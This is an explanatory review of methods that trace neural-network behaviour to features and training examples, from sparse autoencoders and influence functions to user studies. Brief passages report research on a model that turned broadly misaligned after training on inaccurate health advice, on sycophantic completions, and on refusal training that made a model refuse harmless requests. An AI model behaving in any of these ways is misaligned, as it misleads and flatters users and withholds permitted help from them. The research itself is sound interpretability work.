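A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains on the activations of another network. It turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, called features:

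f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

W is a table of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and g is a function that sets most of the features to zero. A second table of weights approximately rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate copies that use few active features, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept.

A layer with two units shows why this could help. Suppose the layer represents "red" with activations of (0.8, 0.6) and "pointed" with (0.6, −0.8). Both units take part in both concepts. A program can recover "red" by multiplying the activations by 0.8 and 0.6 and adding the results, and it can recover "pointed" in the same way with 0.6 and −0.8. The new input is a red ball, and the last two rows give the amounts that two training photographs added to the units' activations on that input:

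| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Red" | "Pointed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the red ball | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Added by a photograph of a tomato | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Added by a photograph of an arrowhead | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 is the most active, and the arrowhead added more to it than the tomato did. A program that explains single units would therefore show an arrowhead to explain the response to a red ball. If it explained the "red" feature instead, it would show the tomato. The 2023 post mentions a similar calculation for converting weight changes from units to features, but leaves it for future work.

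Arora and colleagues point out that sparse-autoencoder features never reproduce the network's activations perfectly, so part of what the network computes ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. In their grammar test, groups of neurons preserved the model's behaviour about as well as groups of features of similar size. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because researchers looked at the outputs of the feed-forward layers, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the groups of neurons about 100 times smaller.

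Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to compute a whole feed-forward layer's output from its input. In 13 transcoders, they found many features that were near copies of single neurons. These copies were often a small share of the features but accounted for around half or more of all feature activity in late layers. The researchers also trained a million-feature transcoder twice, changing only the random starting values. Just 22,000 features closely matched one in the other run, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

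If most features change when someone retrains the tool, then the training example that "built" a feature depends partly on the tool's random start, not only on the network's history. Neurons don't have this problem because they are parts of the network itself.

Features do better than neurons with some narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best feature and the best neuron for each phrase and looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature's text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron's almost never did. Someone who wants to explain a response to one specific phrase would probably do better with features, as long as they check that the features matter to the original network.

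A third option is to build networks whose neurons are easier to understand. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only some units can be active at a time. One model wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict which of 20 texts would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, 43% more often than for an ordinary network with the same loss. The ordinary network's score was therefore about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But this approach requires a new network, so it can't explain one already trained in the usual way.

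### The largest change and the cause of a behaviour

With better units, researchers still have to choose the right ones. OpenAI faced this problem when studying a language model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then started behaving badly on other topics. Its researchers compared the activations of sparse-autoencoder features in this model with those in a model without this training, and picked the features that differed most. They then tested these features by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes.

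Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the first step because the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. For 35 prompts, they collected one good and one bad answer from the same model. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature had favoured the bad answer over the good one:

effect ≈ (activation − average activation) × rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with the activation

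They compared the 100 features with the largest estimated effect on the difference between bad and good answers with the 100 whose activations had changed most. More of the features chosen by estimated effect could steer a model towards or away from bad behaviour, and their average influence was larger. The same was true of a second model, which agreed with users when it shouldn't have. These are changes in activations, not weights, but the lookup method also assumes that a larger change is more important.

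The same feature ranked first in both cases, and strengthening it increased bad behaviour in a normal model more than strengthening any other feature they tested. They used GPT-5 to describe the texts that activated it most, and it described them as long political arguments. But when they strengthened the feature, the model wrote provocative and aggressive text, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. A user who saw only one of the political articles would have been unlikely to guess this.

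## Would the neuron be different if the example had been left out?

The lookup method shows how much a training example changed a unit during one training run. A user who sees the example next to the network's answer will probably conclude that the network would have answered differently without it, but the method doesn't support this counterfactual claim about a second training run. An example can account for much of how a unit changed during training and still make almost no difference to how the unit turns out.

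### Two photographs of the same cat

Suppose the training data contain two nearly identical photographs of the cat with folded ears. As before, the whisker weight starts at 0.4, the learning rate is 0.1, and the unit should output 1 for a cat. The ear input is zero, so only the whisker weight changes. Each update on a photograph moves the weight a tenth of the way to 1. Training goes through the pair 50 times, always in the same order.

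| Training data | Final whisker weight | Credit to first photograph | Credit to second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both photographs | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.284 |
| Second photograph only | 0.997 | – | 0.597 |
| Neither | 0.400 | – | – |

The program attributes more than half of the weight's rise to the first photograph. But without it, the weight would have ended only 0.003 lower, because the second photograph would have raised it almost as much as the two did together. Leaving out both lowers the weight by 0.6, about 200 times as much as leaving out either one. The same thing can happen without duplicates. If thousands of ordinary cat photographs affect a network in much the same way, leaving out any one of them changes it very little.

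The history can also miss an example that mattered. Suppose a unit with weight u passes its activation to a second unit with weight v, and that u starts at 0 and v at 1. Example E has an input of 1 and a label of 1. It raises u to 0.1 but leaves v unchanged, because the second unit's input is still zero. Example F, with the same input and label, then raises v by 0.009. The program attributes the second unit's entire change to F. Without E, the second unit's input would still have been zero when F arrived, and F wouldn't have changed v.

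### Training again without the example

The direct way to test a counterfactual is leave-one-out retraining. Someone trains the network again without the example z and measures how the unit's activation on the new input differs:

effect of leaving out z = activation without z − activation with z

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of removing an example the gold standard for training data attribution, but describes it as infeasible to compute for a whole data set because each example needs its own training run. For LeNet-5, which was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, that means 60,000 runs.

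Checking an example the lookup method has chosen takes one more training run without that example, plus a few runs without random examples for comparison. Neither of the two papers on the method includes this test. It would have been practical for the Mario network, whose first layer could produce at most eight different explanations.

Hidden units are harder to compare between runs, because networks that start from different random weights can learn similar things in different units. Unit 12 in one network may not correspond to unit 12 in another. The second run should therefore start from the same weights as the first. It should also skip the steps that used the example and keep the rest in their original order. Output units are easier to compare, because the labels determine what each one represents.

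Berdoz and colleagues used retraining to check their method. They trained a small language model on two million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg and had it generate short texts. For each text, they briefly trained one copy of the model to make the text more probable and another to make it less probable, then ranked the training passages by how much their loss differed between the two copies. For four of the texts, they retrained the model from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, which is 0.1% to 0.6% of the data. This raised the loss on the generated texts more than leaving out the top passages from three other methods did. Four texts are a small sample, and because the passages were removed in groups, the test doesn't show the effect of any single one.

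### The same data in a different run

Because the chosen example depends on the order of training, Khadivpour and Guzdial concluded that being chosen shows an example's relevance to a model with a particular training history, not an inherent quality of the example. For instance, if the twin photographs swapped places in the training order, the second would receive the credit of 0.316 and the first 0.284, and the user would see the second photograph instead of the first.

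Khadivpour and colleagues used a different random seed for each of their three training runs on handwritten digits. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights. They selected 40 images per run, four for each of the ten output units: the one that produced the largest increase, the one that ranked first for increases most often, and the corresponding two for decreases.

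Some images recurred in all three runs, while others appeared in only one. The paper doesn't report how many recurred, but with 60,000 images to choose from, even a few would be far more than expected by chance. The ranking therefore seems to depend partly on the images themselves, perhaps on how unusual they look, and partly on the run.

Khadivpour and colleagues defend this dependence on the training run by arguing that other example-based methods are designed to find objective properties of the training data, often by approximating leave-one-out retraining. Because training is partly random, the examples those methods select may not be the ones that most shaped a particular finished model. This argument is reasonable for the Mario editor, whose user works with one agent and has no interest in how another might have turned out.

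The argument is weaker for someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose two training runs give the same answer to the same input but lead to different training images. The user then can't learn from either image what in the data reliably produces this answer. If the user deletes the first run's image and retrains, another image ranks highest, and the answer may well stay the same.

Even if an explanation can reasonably depend on the training run, it still needs a counterfactual test. A user asking about one particular model may also want to know whether the example made a difference to it. Retraining from the same starting weights, with the example left out and the others in the same order, would answer that question.

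### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the finished network alone. The reasoning goes like this:

1. At the end of training, the pulls of all n examples on the weights cancel out, so the average gradient is zero.
2. Without example z, they no longer cancel. The imbalance is ∇L(z)/n, where ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each weight.
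3. The weights move until the remaining pulls balance again. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, a table of how quickly each gradient changes as each weight moves. The estimated move is H⁻¹∇L(z)/n.
4. The unit's activation on the new input x changes by the inner product of this move and ∇a(x), which lists how fast the activation changes with each weight.

Put together, this gives:

effect of leaving out z ≈ (1/n) ⟨∇a(x), H⁻¹∇L(z)⟩

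Koh and Liang's formula used the loss on a new input instead of the activation. Chen and colleagues show in their derivation that any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights can replace the loss.

The formula is easy to check on a unit with a single weight. Suppose 100 photographs all show cats and have an input of 1, but one is mislabelled 0. The weight that minimises the average loss is 0.99, so the activation on a new cat with an input of 1 is also 0.99.

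| Photograph left out | Gradient at the end of training | Estimated change in activation | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled cat | 0.99 | +0.0099 | +0.0100 |
| Correctly labelled cat | −0.01 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |

The estimates are almost exact. Leaving out a correctly labelled cat has hardly any effect, because 98 others hold the weight in place.

The Hessian accounts for how many other examples constrain a weight. Here it is a single number, 1. If only ten of the 100 photographs had an input of 1 and the rest had 0, the Hessian would be 0.1. With one of the ten mislabelled, the weight would settle at 0.9, and the estimated effect of leaving out the mistake would be 0.09, about nine times as large as before. Retraining without the mistake would show an actual effect of 0.10.

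The formula differs from the lookup method in two ways. It uses only the final weights, so an example doesn't score highly just because it caused a large update early in training. It also includes weights in earlier layers, which affect the activation by changing the unit's inputs.

The Hessian is difficult to compute for a real network because it has one entry for every pair of weights. LeNet-5's Hessian has 3.8 billion entries and takes up about 15 gigabytes, roughly as much as the lookup method's table of accounts. Larger networks require approximations. A common one, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from statistics about the layer's inputs and error signals.

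### What the estimates match in a neural network

The reasoning above assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Most neural networks meet neither condition. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained the network after each removal, and compared the actual change in test loss with the estimated change.

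For logistic regression, which amounts to a single sigmoid unit, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the results of retraining. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was 0.032, so the estimates were practically useless for predicting those results. But for the same network, they had a correlation of 0.974 with a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function.

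To compute this quantity, a program starts from the finished weights, w₀, and looks for new weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(new output, old output) − (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training examples, where D measures the size of each change. The second term rewards a higher loss on z. The third keeps the weights near their old values, and the constant λ sets how strongly it does so. The result is a slightly edited version of the finished network that does worse on z but otherwise behaves much as before.

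Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern in four convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation of the influence estimates with three measures of what happens when an example is removed:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
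| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 examples removed per network, many of the correlations in the first two columns could be due to chance, but the last column is clearly different.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" traces the mismatch with retraining to five causes. Three arise because the estimate and retraining measure different things. Retraining starts from scratch, whereas the estimate describes what happens near the finished weights. Programs also add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this term penalises moving far from those weights. And because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, training further without an example mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of training longer. The other two causes are approximation errors, which were at least ten times smaller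 for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. They consider this quantity good enough for many purposes, including finding mislabelled examples. But a small edit to the finished network is a poor guide to how a unit would have developed without the example. Their experiments measured outputs and losses, so they don't show how well such estimates work for hidden units.

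### Tracing a component and then changing the data

Chen and colleagues' Mechanistic Data Attribution, introduced in 2026, applies influence functions to a single component of a language model and then tests the result by changing the training data. Someone who uses the method has to choose three things: a measure for finding the component, the weights that belong to it, and a function f that measures how well it does its job. The influence of a training text z is then

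−⟨∇L(z), H⁻¹∇f⟩

where the gradients and the Hessian cover only the component's own weights. A positive value means that giving the text more weight would strengthen the component's behaviour. For a neuron, Chen and colleagues suggest using its activation on inputs that should trigger it as f, and its input and output weights as the component. They didn't test this on neurons.

They tested two kinds of attention head instead. An induction head copies patterns. After the sequence "A B … A", it raises the probability that B comes next. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. For induction heads, f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat.

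Chen and colleagues trained four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, from scratch with the official settings, seeds and order of data. They scored all the training texts from the period in which each head formed, and selected roughly the top tenth. In one set of runs they ignored the gradients of these texts, and in another they inserted extra copies of them. As a control, they did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen texts.

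For both kinds of head, removing the selected texts delayed or weakened the head's formation, and repeating them sped it up. The random texts had almost no effect. These results matter more than the influence scores, because the models were still changing quickly and their formula assumes that training has finished.

The main measure for induction heads was how much the head attends to the right place in a repeated sequence. Chen and colleagues also switched off the head in the smallest model and measured how much the score of the correct next token fell. The interventions changed both measures in the same way, so the training data had affected what the head contributes to the output as well as where it attends.

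The texts that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, computer code, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition alone didn't fully explain their effect. Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same repeated word sequences and a similar mix of sources, and it strengthened the head less than the selected texts did.

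They then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential texts for the 14-million-parameter model and write programs that generate new text with these patterns. Adding the artificial text strengthened induction heads in all four models:

| Pythia model | Training steps analysed | Texts scored | Texts selected | Induction score without artificial text | With artificial text |
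|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (80,000 for removal) | 0.508 | 0.558 |

For the largest model, text based on its own most influential examples raised the score only to 0.521, less than text based on the smallest model's examples did. The head evidently grew stronger from a type of pattern that many different texts can contain.

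Other experiments support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from earlier or later in training. These also worked, and always better than random texts. When they ignored 95% of the texts while the head was forming, it still developed to some extent. Models trained with and without the selected texts ended up with similar induction scores.

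Given these results, the removed texts seem necessary only for the head to develop on schedule, though Chen and colleagues describe them as necessary for it to develop. The head would almost certainly have formed without any single one of them. If the top 100,000 texts account for half of the total influence, each contributes 0.0005% of the total on average. The top-ranked text could still usefully illustrate the pattern for a user, but it would be a mistake to present it as the reason the head exists.

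Even a large change to one component may not change what the model can do. In the 14-million-parameter model, the interventions moved most heads in the same direction, by up to about 0.1. In the largest model, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. Other heads seem to have taken over some of its function. Leaving out a training example can therefore change a unit without changing the model's answer.

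The ranking was stable when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with different random seeds. They describe this as a test of randomness in the analysis pipeline, so it doesn't show that models with different starting weights would produce the same ranking. The method also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a text changes an earlier head that the induction head depends on.

The full set of experiments took about 800 GPU-hours. Scoring the data took 12 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. Retraining a model of that size would have taken too much compute, so the evidence from changing the data only covers models with up to 160 million parameters.

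### From a component to a behaviour

Mechanistic Data Attribution requires knowing which component to study, which may be unclear for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) therefore traces training examples to a simple formula that approximates the behaviour. The formula uses a weighted sum of 75 sparse-autoencoder features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to begin its answer with "I can't".

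They analysed 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, the program does the following:

1. Take one training step on the pair, starting from the original model.
2. Measure how the 75 features and the probability of "I can't" change on a separate set of prompts.
3. Calculate how the weights in the formula would change as a result.

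This instead shows what would happen if the model now learned from the example once. Someone deciding whether to add the example to the training data may find that more useful than a history of past training. But a single step leaves out how the example interacts with others over a full training run.

The analysis showed that examples often affect features unrelated to their content. One pair trained the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, the weight that stood out most belonged to a feature for violent scenes, and it moved towards refusal. But the weight of a feature for questions about religious and ethnic groups also moved towards refusal, and the weight of a feature for copyright permissions moved towards compliance.

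To see whether this could help choose training data, Habibi and colleagues removed pairs whose main effects fell on the wrong features and trained the model again. In one version a fixed rule chose the pairs, and in the other people reviewed the flagged pairs first. The table shows how often the model responded correctly, by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

| Training data | Accuracy according to an AI judge, 200 prompts | Score based on the probability of "I can't", 5,000 prompts |
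|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 84.3% |
| Without pairs chosen by the rule | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Without pairs chosen by people | 84.0% | 86.7% |

On the judge's 200 prompts, removing pairs by human review led to nine more correct responses than training on all the pairs, and removing them by the automatic rule led to one more. The original model still did slightly better than any trained version, because training made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues used one random seed and didn't compare their choices with random removal, so the gains could come from training on fewer pairs or on a different mix of harmful and harmless ones.

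The formula is also a rough approximation. It predicted with 64% to 70% accuracy whether the model would refuse. On the prompts that mixed harmful and harmless requests, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68% for always predicting that the model would comply. The method would also miss any effect an example had on the model's refusals that the 75 features don't capture.

### Averaging over many networks

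Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by looking at many sets of weights close to those of the trained network. A program moves the weights repeatedly by small training steps with random noise, while a penalty pulls them back towards their trained values. At each stop, it records the loss on every training example and the quantity of interest, which could be a unit's activation. The influence of training example z on the activation is then

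influence of z = −covariance(loss on z, activation on x)

The covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that at three stops the loss on z is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while the activation on the new input is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The covariance is −0.01, so the influence is +0.01. Weights that fit z better also produce a stronger activation, so giving z more weight in training should raise the activation.

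This method works for any network whose outputs change smoothly with its weights, whereas EK-FAC works only for certain kinds of layer. Kreer and colleagues report that it predicts the results of retraining experiments as well as the best approximations of classical influence functions. For an image network, both methods often selected similar or identical training images. It takes less computation than EK-FAC when there are only a few questions to answer, but it requires running all the training examples through the network at every stop. Their experiments measure influence on losses, so its accuracy for the activations of hidden units remains untested.

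Sampling around one trained network still doesn't capture the differences between training runs. Accounting for them means comparing the distribution of networks that training could produce with the example to the distribution it could produce without it. Suppose an output unit's activation on an input varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, and leaving out the example lowers the average by 0.01. Two runs with different seeds will usually differ by far more than 0.01, whether or not the example is present. Even with 3,200 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be 0.005, half the size of the effect. Using the same seeds for both kinds of run could reduce the standard error considerably, provided that leaving out one example doesn't greatly change the rest of training.

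## Do these explanations help anyone predict or correct a model?

A training example can be a useful explanation even if the network would have turned out the same without it. For example, a game designer who sees a finished level full of Goombas may correctly guess that the agent is about to add more, which helps the designer whether or not that level influenced the agent. Usefulness therefore has to be tested separately from causation. The obvious test is to show people the explanations and measure whether they predict the model's behaviour better or catch more of its mistakes. The two papers on the lookup method report several tests of usefulness, but only one involved people.

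### Predicting additions to a Mario level

Khadivpour and Guzdial used recordings of people building Mario levels with an AI partner. At each point in a recording, they gave the unfinished level to their network, looked up the most responsible training example and took the finished level it came from. Then they compared this level with what the AI partner added next. They reasoned that if the two were similar, seeing the level would have prepared a designer for the addition.

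They measured similarity with a "local overlap ratio". The program lists every non-empty three-by-three square in the addition and in the level, then pairs up identical squares, using each only once. The ratio is the number of pairs divided by the number of squares listed from the addition, so it is 1 if the level contains all of them. For comparison, they calculated the ratio for 20 random levels from the training data. They kept only cases where the partner added more than ten pieces.

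| Who made the additions | Cases | Overlap with most responsible level | Overlap with random levels | Cases in which the most responsible level did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier AI partners | 38 | 0.4653 | 0.3841 | 79% |
| The Mario agent | 46 | 0.2880 | 0.2472 | 67% |

In the first row, the earlier partners chose the additions, and Khadivpour and Guzdial treated those additions as their own network's. The network had learned from sessions with these partners, so the result mainly shows that levels from such sessions resemble what the partners tend to add, and it doesn't really test an explanation. The second row is closer to the intended use, and its advantage over random levels is half as large.

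For an addition of a dozen pieces, which can touch at most 108 squares, a difference of 0.04 means about four more matching squares. Khadivpour and Guzdial write that it means about 20 more, and call this a large perceptual difference. That would require an addition with about 500 non-empty squares, but a section of a level has room for only 494.

Random levels are also a weak baseline. Fuller levels tend to score higher on the ratio, because each extra square is another chance of a match and squares that don't match carry no penalty. The program has at most eight possible explanations, and if one or two of them are densely built levels, it will beat random levels no matter what the agent is doing. A simple check would be to pair each addition with the explanation for a different addition and see whether the overlap falls. Another useful comparison would be with the unfinished level already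 on the designer's screen, which might resemble the next addition just as much.

The second test covered decisions that designers reversed, either by deleting an addition they had first kept or by restoring one they had deleted. Khadivpour and Guzdial assumed that other changes to the level in the meantime had led the designer to reconsider. They collected all the changes between the two decisions and measured how much these overlapped with the most responsible level. A large overlap might mean that the explanation would have led the designer to the final decision sooner.

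| Who made the additions | Reversed decisions | Overlap with most responsible level | Overlap with random levels | Cases in which the most responsible level did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier AI partners | 29 | 0.1717 | 0.1647 | 19 |
| The Mario agent | 59 | 0.2665 | 0.2328 | 35 |

These results are weaker. Coin tosses would match or beat 19 out of 29 about 7% of the time, and 35 out of 59 about 10% of the time. Even a large overlap would be hard to interpret, because it counts in favour of the explanation whether the designer should have kept or deleted the piece. In 78 of the 88 cases, the designer had kept an addition too long, and a finished level full of similar pieces might have led them to keep it even longer.

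No designer saw an explanation in either test. Khadivpour and Guzdial acknowledge that a study with people would be the natural way to evaluate the method, and suggest first using a second AI in place of the person.

### A second network in place of a person

In 2022, Khadivpour and colleagues tested whether these explanations help predict a model's errors. They trained one network to classify images and a second to predict whether the first one's answer was right. One version of the second network received only the image. The others also received one of three training images as an explanation: the most responsible image, an image picked by influence functions (which estimate the effect of leaving an example out), or the nearest neighbour (the image of the predicted class with the most similar pixels). If an explanation made the second network more accurate, they took this as a sign that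 it might also help people.

They repeated the experiment with film reviews that the first network had to classify as positive or negative. The table shows how often the second network correctly predicted whether the first was right:

| Explanation | CIFAR-10 photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Most responsible example | 0.641 | 0.747 |
| Influence functions | 0.612 | Not tested |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.582 | 0.626 |
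| None | 0.586 | 0.686 |

The other reported figures imply that the first network was wrong on half of the test photographs, so guessing would score 0.5. The most responsible images gave the best result, 0.029 above influence functions. With thousands of test photographs, that lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test images. But Khadivpour and colleagues report only one result per method, and training the second network again might change its accuracy by a similar amount.

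The explanations could also help even if their content doesn't matter. If the lookup table gives each unit a fixed training image, the second network can use the image to identify which unit was most active in the first. If the first network is often wrong when a certain unit is most active, and that unit's image is a photograph of a truck, the second network can learn to answer "wrong" whenever it receives that photograph, just as it could learn to respond to a number or a coloured square. Replacing each unit's image with an arbitrary one, fixed for that unit, would show how much of the gain comes from identifying the unit.

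The score of 0.747 in the table for film reviews is only slightly better than the 0.733 that a program would get by always answering "right", since the first network classified 73.3% of the reviews correctly. The second network came close to always giving that answer. It answered "right" for 97.4% of the reviews that the first network had classified correctly, and its precision implies that it recognised only about one mistake in six. The precision and recall without an explanation fit a test set in which the first network was right about 53% of the time, so the different versions may not have been tested on the same mix of reviews.

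*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that explainable AI relies heavily on automatic scores to judge explanations, and that user studies are less common and have produced mixed evidence. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) introduces one such score for choosing which 1, 5, 10 or 25 training examples to show.

### Three hundred people guess a network's answers

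Khadivpour and colleagues also ran a study with 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They trained a VGG-16 network to sort photographs into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. The participants had to guess which of the five classes the network had chosen, not what the photograph showed.

The study compared six kinds of explanation. Three of them, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, mark the parts of the photograph that mattered for the prediction. The other three show a training image: the most responsible image, one picked by influence functions, or the nearest neighbour. Each participant went through the following steps:

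1. Read a short tutorial and see two examples from each of two randomly assigned kinds of explanation.
2. Look at five photographs with both explanations, the correct class and the network's answer.
3. Look at five new photographs with both explanations, and guess the network's answer.
4. Choose which of the two explanations was easier to understand and which they preferred.

Participants received 3 dollars, plus 20 cents for every correct guess. The network was wrong on half of each person's ten photographs. These are the full results:

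| | Most responsible image | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP | Influence functions | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen as more understandable | 59 | 59 | 50 | 36 | 46 | 50 |
| Times preferred | 53 | 59 | 45 | 47 | 42 | 51 |
| Accuracy of everyone who saw it (%) | 62.6 ± 3.7 | 54.8 ± 8.9 | 56.2 ± 11.5 | 55.4 ± 9.0 | 50.2 ± 7.9 | 64.8 ± 7.7 |
| Accuracy of those who preferred it (%) | 83.64 | 47.47 | 50.0 | 53.33 | 42.72 | 81.50 |

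Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Khadivpour and colleagues write that 75 people saw each method. But six methods make 15 pairs, 20 people saw each pair, and each method belongs to five pairs, which makes 100 viewers per method. The number of viewers affects the vote shares, since 59 votes would be 79% of 75 viewers but 59% of 100. The row of preferences adds up to 297 instead of 300. The two rows of accuracies also imply slightly different averages for the whole study, about 57% and 60%.

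Someone who ignored the explanations and named what is in the photograph would correctly predict the network's answer half the time, because the network is right half the time. The 57% average is only a little better than that.

The nearest neighbour had the highest overall accuracy, though it uses no information about how the network learned except the class the network finally predicted. The most responsible image came a close second, and the difference between the two was not significant. Both did significantly better than influence functions, and Khadivpour and colleagues found no other significant differences in accuracy.

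### When the explanation gives away the answer

The scores were probably high because both methods showed an image of the class the network had predicted. For the dark cat that the network misclassified as a dog, the explanation was a photograph of a dog. A participant who noticed this pattern in the first five photographs only had to answer "dog". They could get every guess right this way without learning anything about why the network confuses cats with dogs. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP don't give this hint, because they only mark parts of the cat.

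The preference figures fit this account. People who preferred the most responsible image guessed correctly 84% of the time. If 100 people saw that image, the 47 who preferred their other explanation must have been right only about 39% of the time. Apparently some participants worked out what the training image meant and others didn't. We can't conclude from the 84% that the explanation caused the better guesses, because people stated their preference after the task and may have chosen whichever explanation had seemed to work.

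Khadivpour and colleagues acknowledge that the training images reveal the predicted class, but doubt that this was the main factor. They point out that influence functions should reveal it too, yet participants who saw them were right only 50.2% of the time. This would be a good argument if all three methods showed the predicted class equally often, but the paper doesn't report how often each one did. Influence functions tend to pick unusual and mislabelled images, so they may have shown another class more often, or shown the right class in images that people found hard to recognise.

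The study lacks a control in which people see a random training image of the predicted class. If people did as well with that image as with the most responsible one, recording millions of weight changes would have added nothing for them. The results for the nearest neighbour, the closest thing to this control in the study, suggest that this could well be the case. Khadivpour and colleagues conclude that nearest neighbours told people the class without helping them understand what the network had learned, and the same conclusion fits their own method.

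They also think the study supports using a second network as a stand-in for people, but the nearest-neighbour results contradict this. The nearest neighbour was the worst explanation for the second network in both experiments and gave the highest overall accuracy for people.

*ProtoTEx* (2022) used random examples as a control in a study where people judged whether a text contained propaganda. Seeing five random training examples reduced people's accuracy to 44%, below that of people who saw no examples. When the model was right half the time, people who saw the examples it had selected did better than those who saw random ones, but worse than those who saw none. Because random examples can reduce accuracy, a study needs a group that sees no explanation as well as a group that sees random examples. The 300-person study had neither.

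*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) used a control much closer to the missing one. It compared training images that a mathematical model of the learner predicted would be helpful with random images of the same category, so category couldn't explain a preference for either set. In one experiment, 74 people tended to prefer the images predicted to be helpful. But this experiment measured which images people liked, not how well people predicted a model.

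Another solution is to take the explanations away before people make their predictions. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), each participant saw 40 film reviews with words highlighted to explain a model's answers, then guessed its answers for 20 new reviews without highlights. Participants guessed 68% of the answers correctly after seeing highlights from LIME, 69% after seeing highlights based on the model's attention, and 75% after seeing random highlights. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that real explanations taught people more than random ones.

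*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment of this kind, with 1,150 participants and explanation methods that mark parts of an image. People saw explanations only during training, then predicted the model's answers for new images. A control condition tested whether explanations helped merely by making the task more engaging. In one task, the model had misclassified half of the images, so knowing the true class helped little. With small changes, this design would also suit training examples. Participants would study several photographs with their most responsible images, then predict the network's answers for new photographs without seeing the images responsible for them.

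Research on doctors who use AI shows why an explanation's effect should be measured separately from the prediction's. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the important regions raised accuracy to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant improvement. If the study had compared only the first and last figures, the explanation would have seemed responsible for a gain that came mostly from the prediction.

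### Finding mislabelled images

The lookup method does better at finding mislabeled training images, a task that doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Khadivpour and colleagues took 1,000 pictures of shirts and T-shirts from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and mislabeled 10% of them. They trained a network on these pictures and ranked each one by how much it had changed the first layer in total, counting increases and decreases alike. Then they went down the list, correcting the wrong labels and retraining the network after each correction.

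Checking 200 pictures in the ranked order found about 44 of the 100 mislabelled ones, 24 more than expected from checking in random order. The network's accuracy on new pictures also rose sooner than with random checking. A person cleaning a data set would probably find the ranking useful, even though more than three quarters of the pictures checked had the right label.

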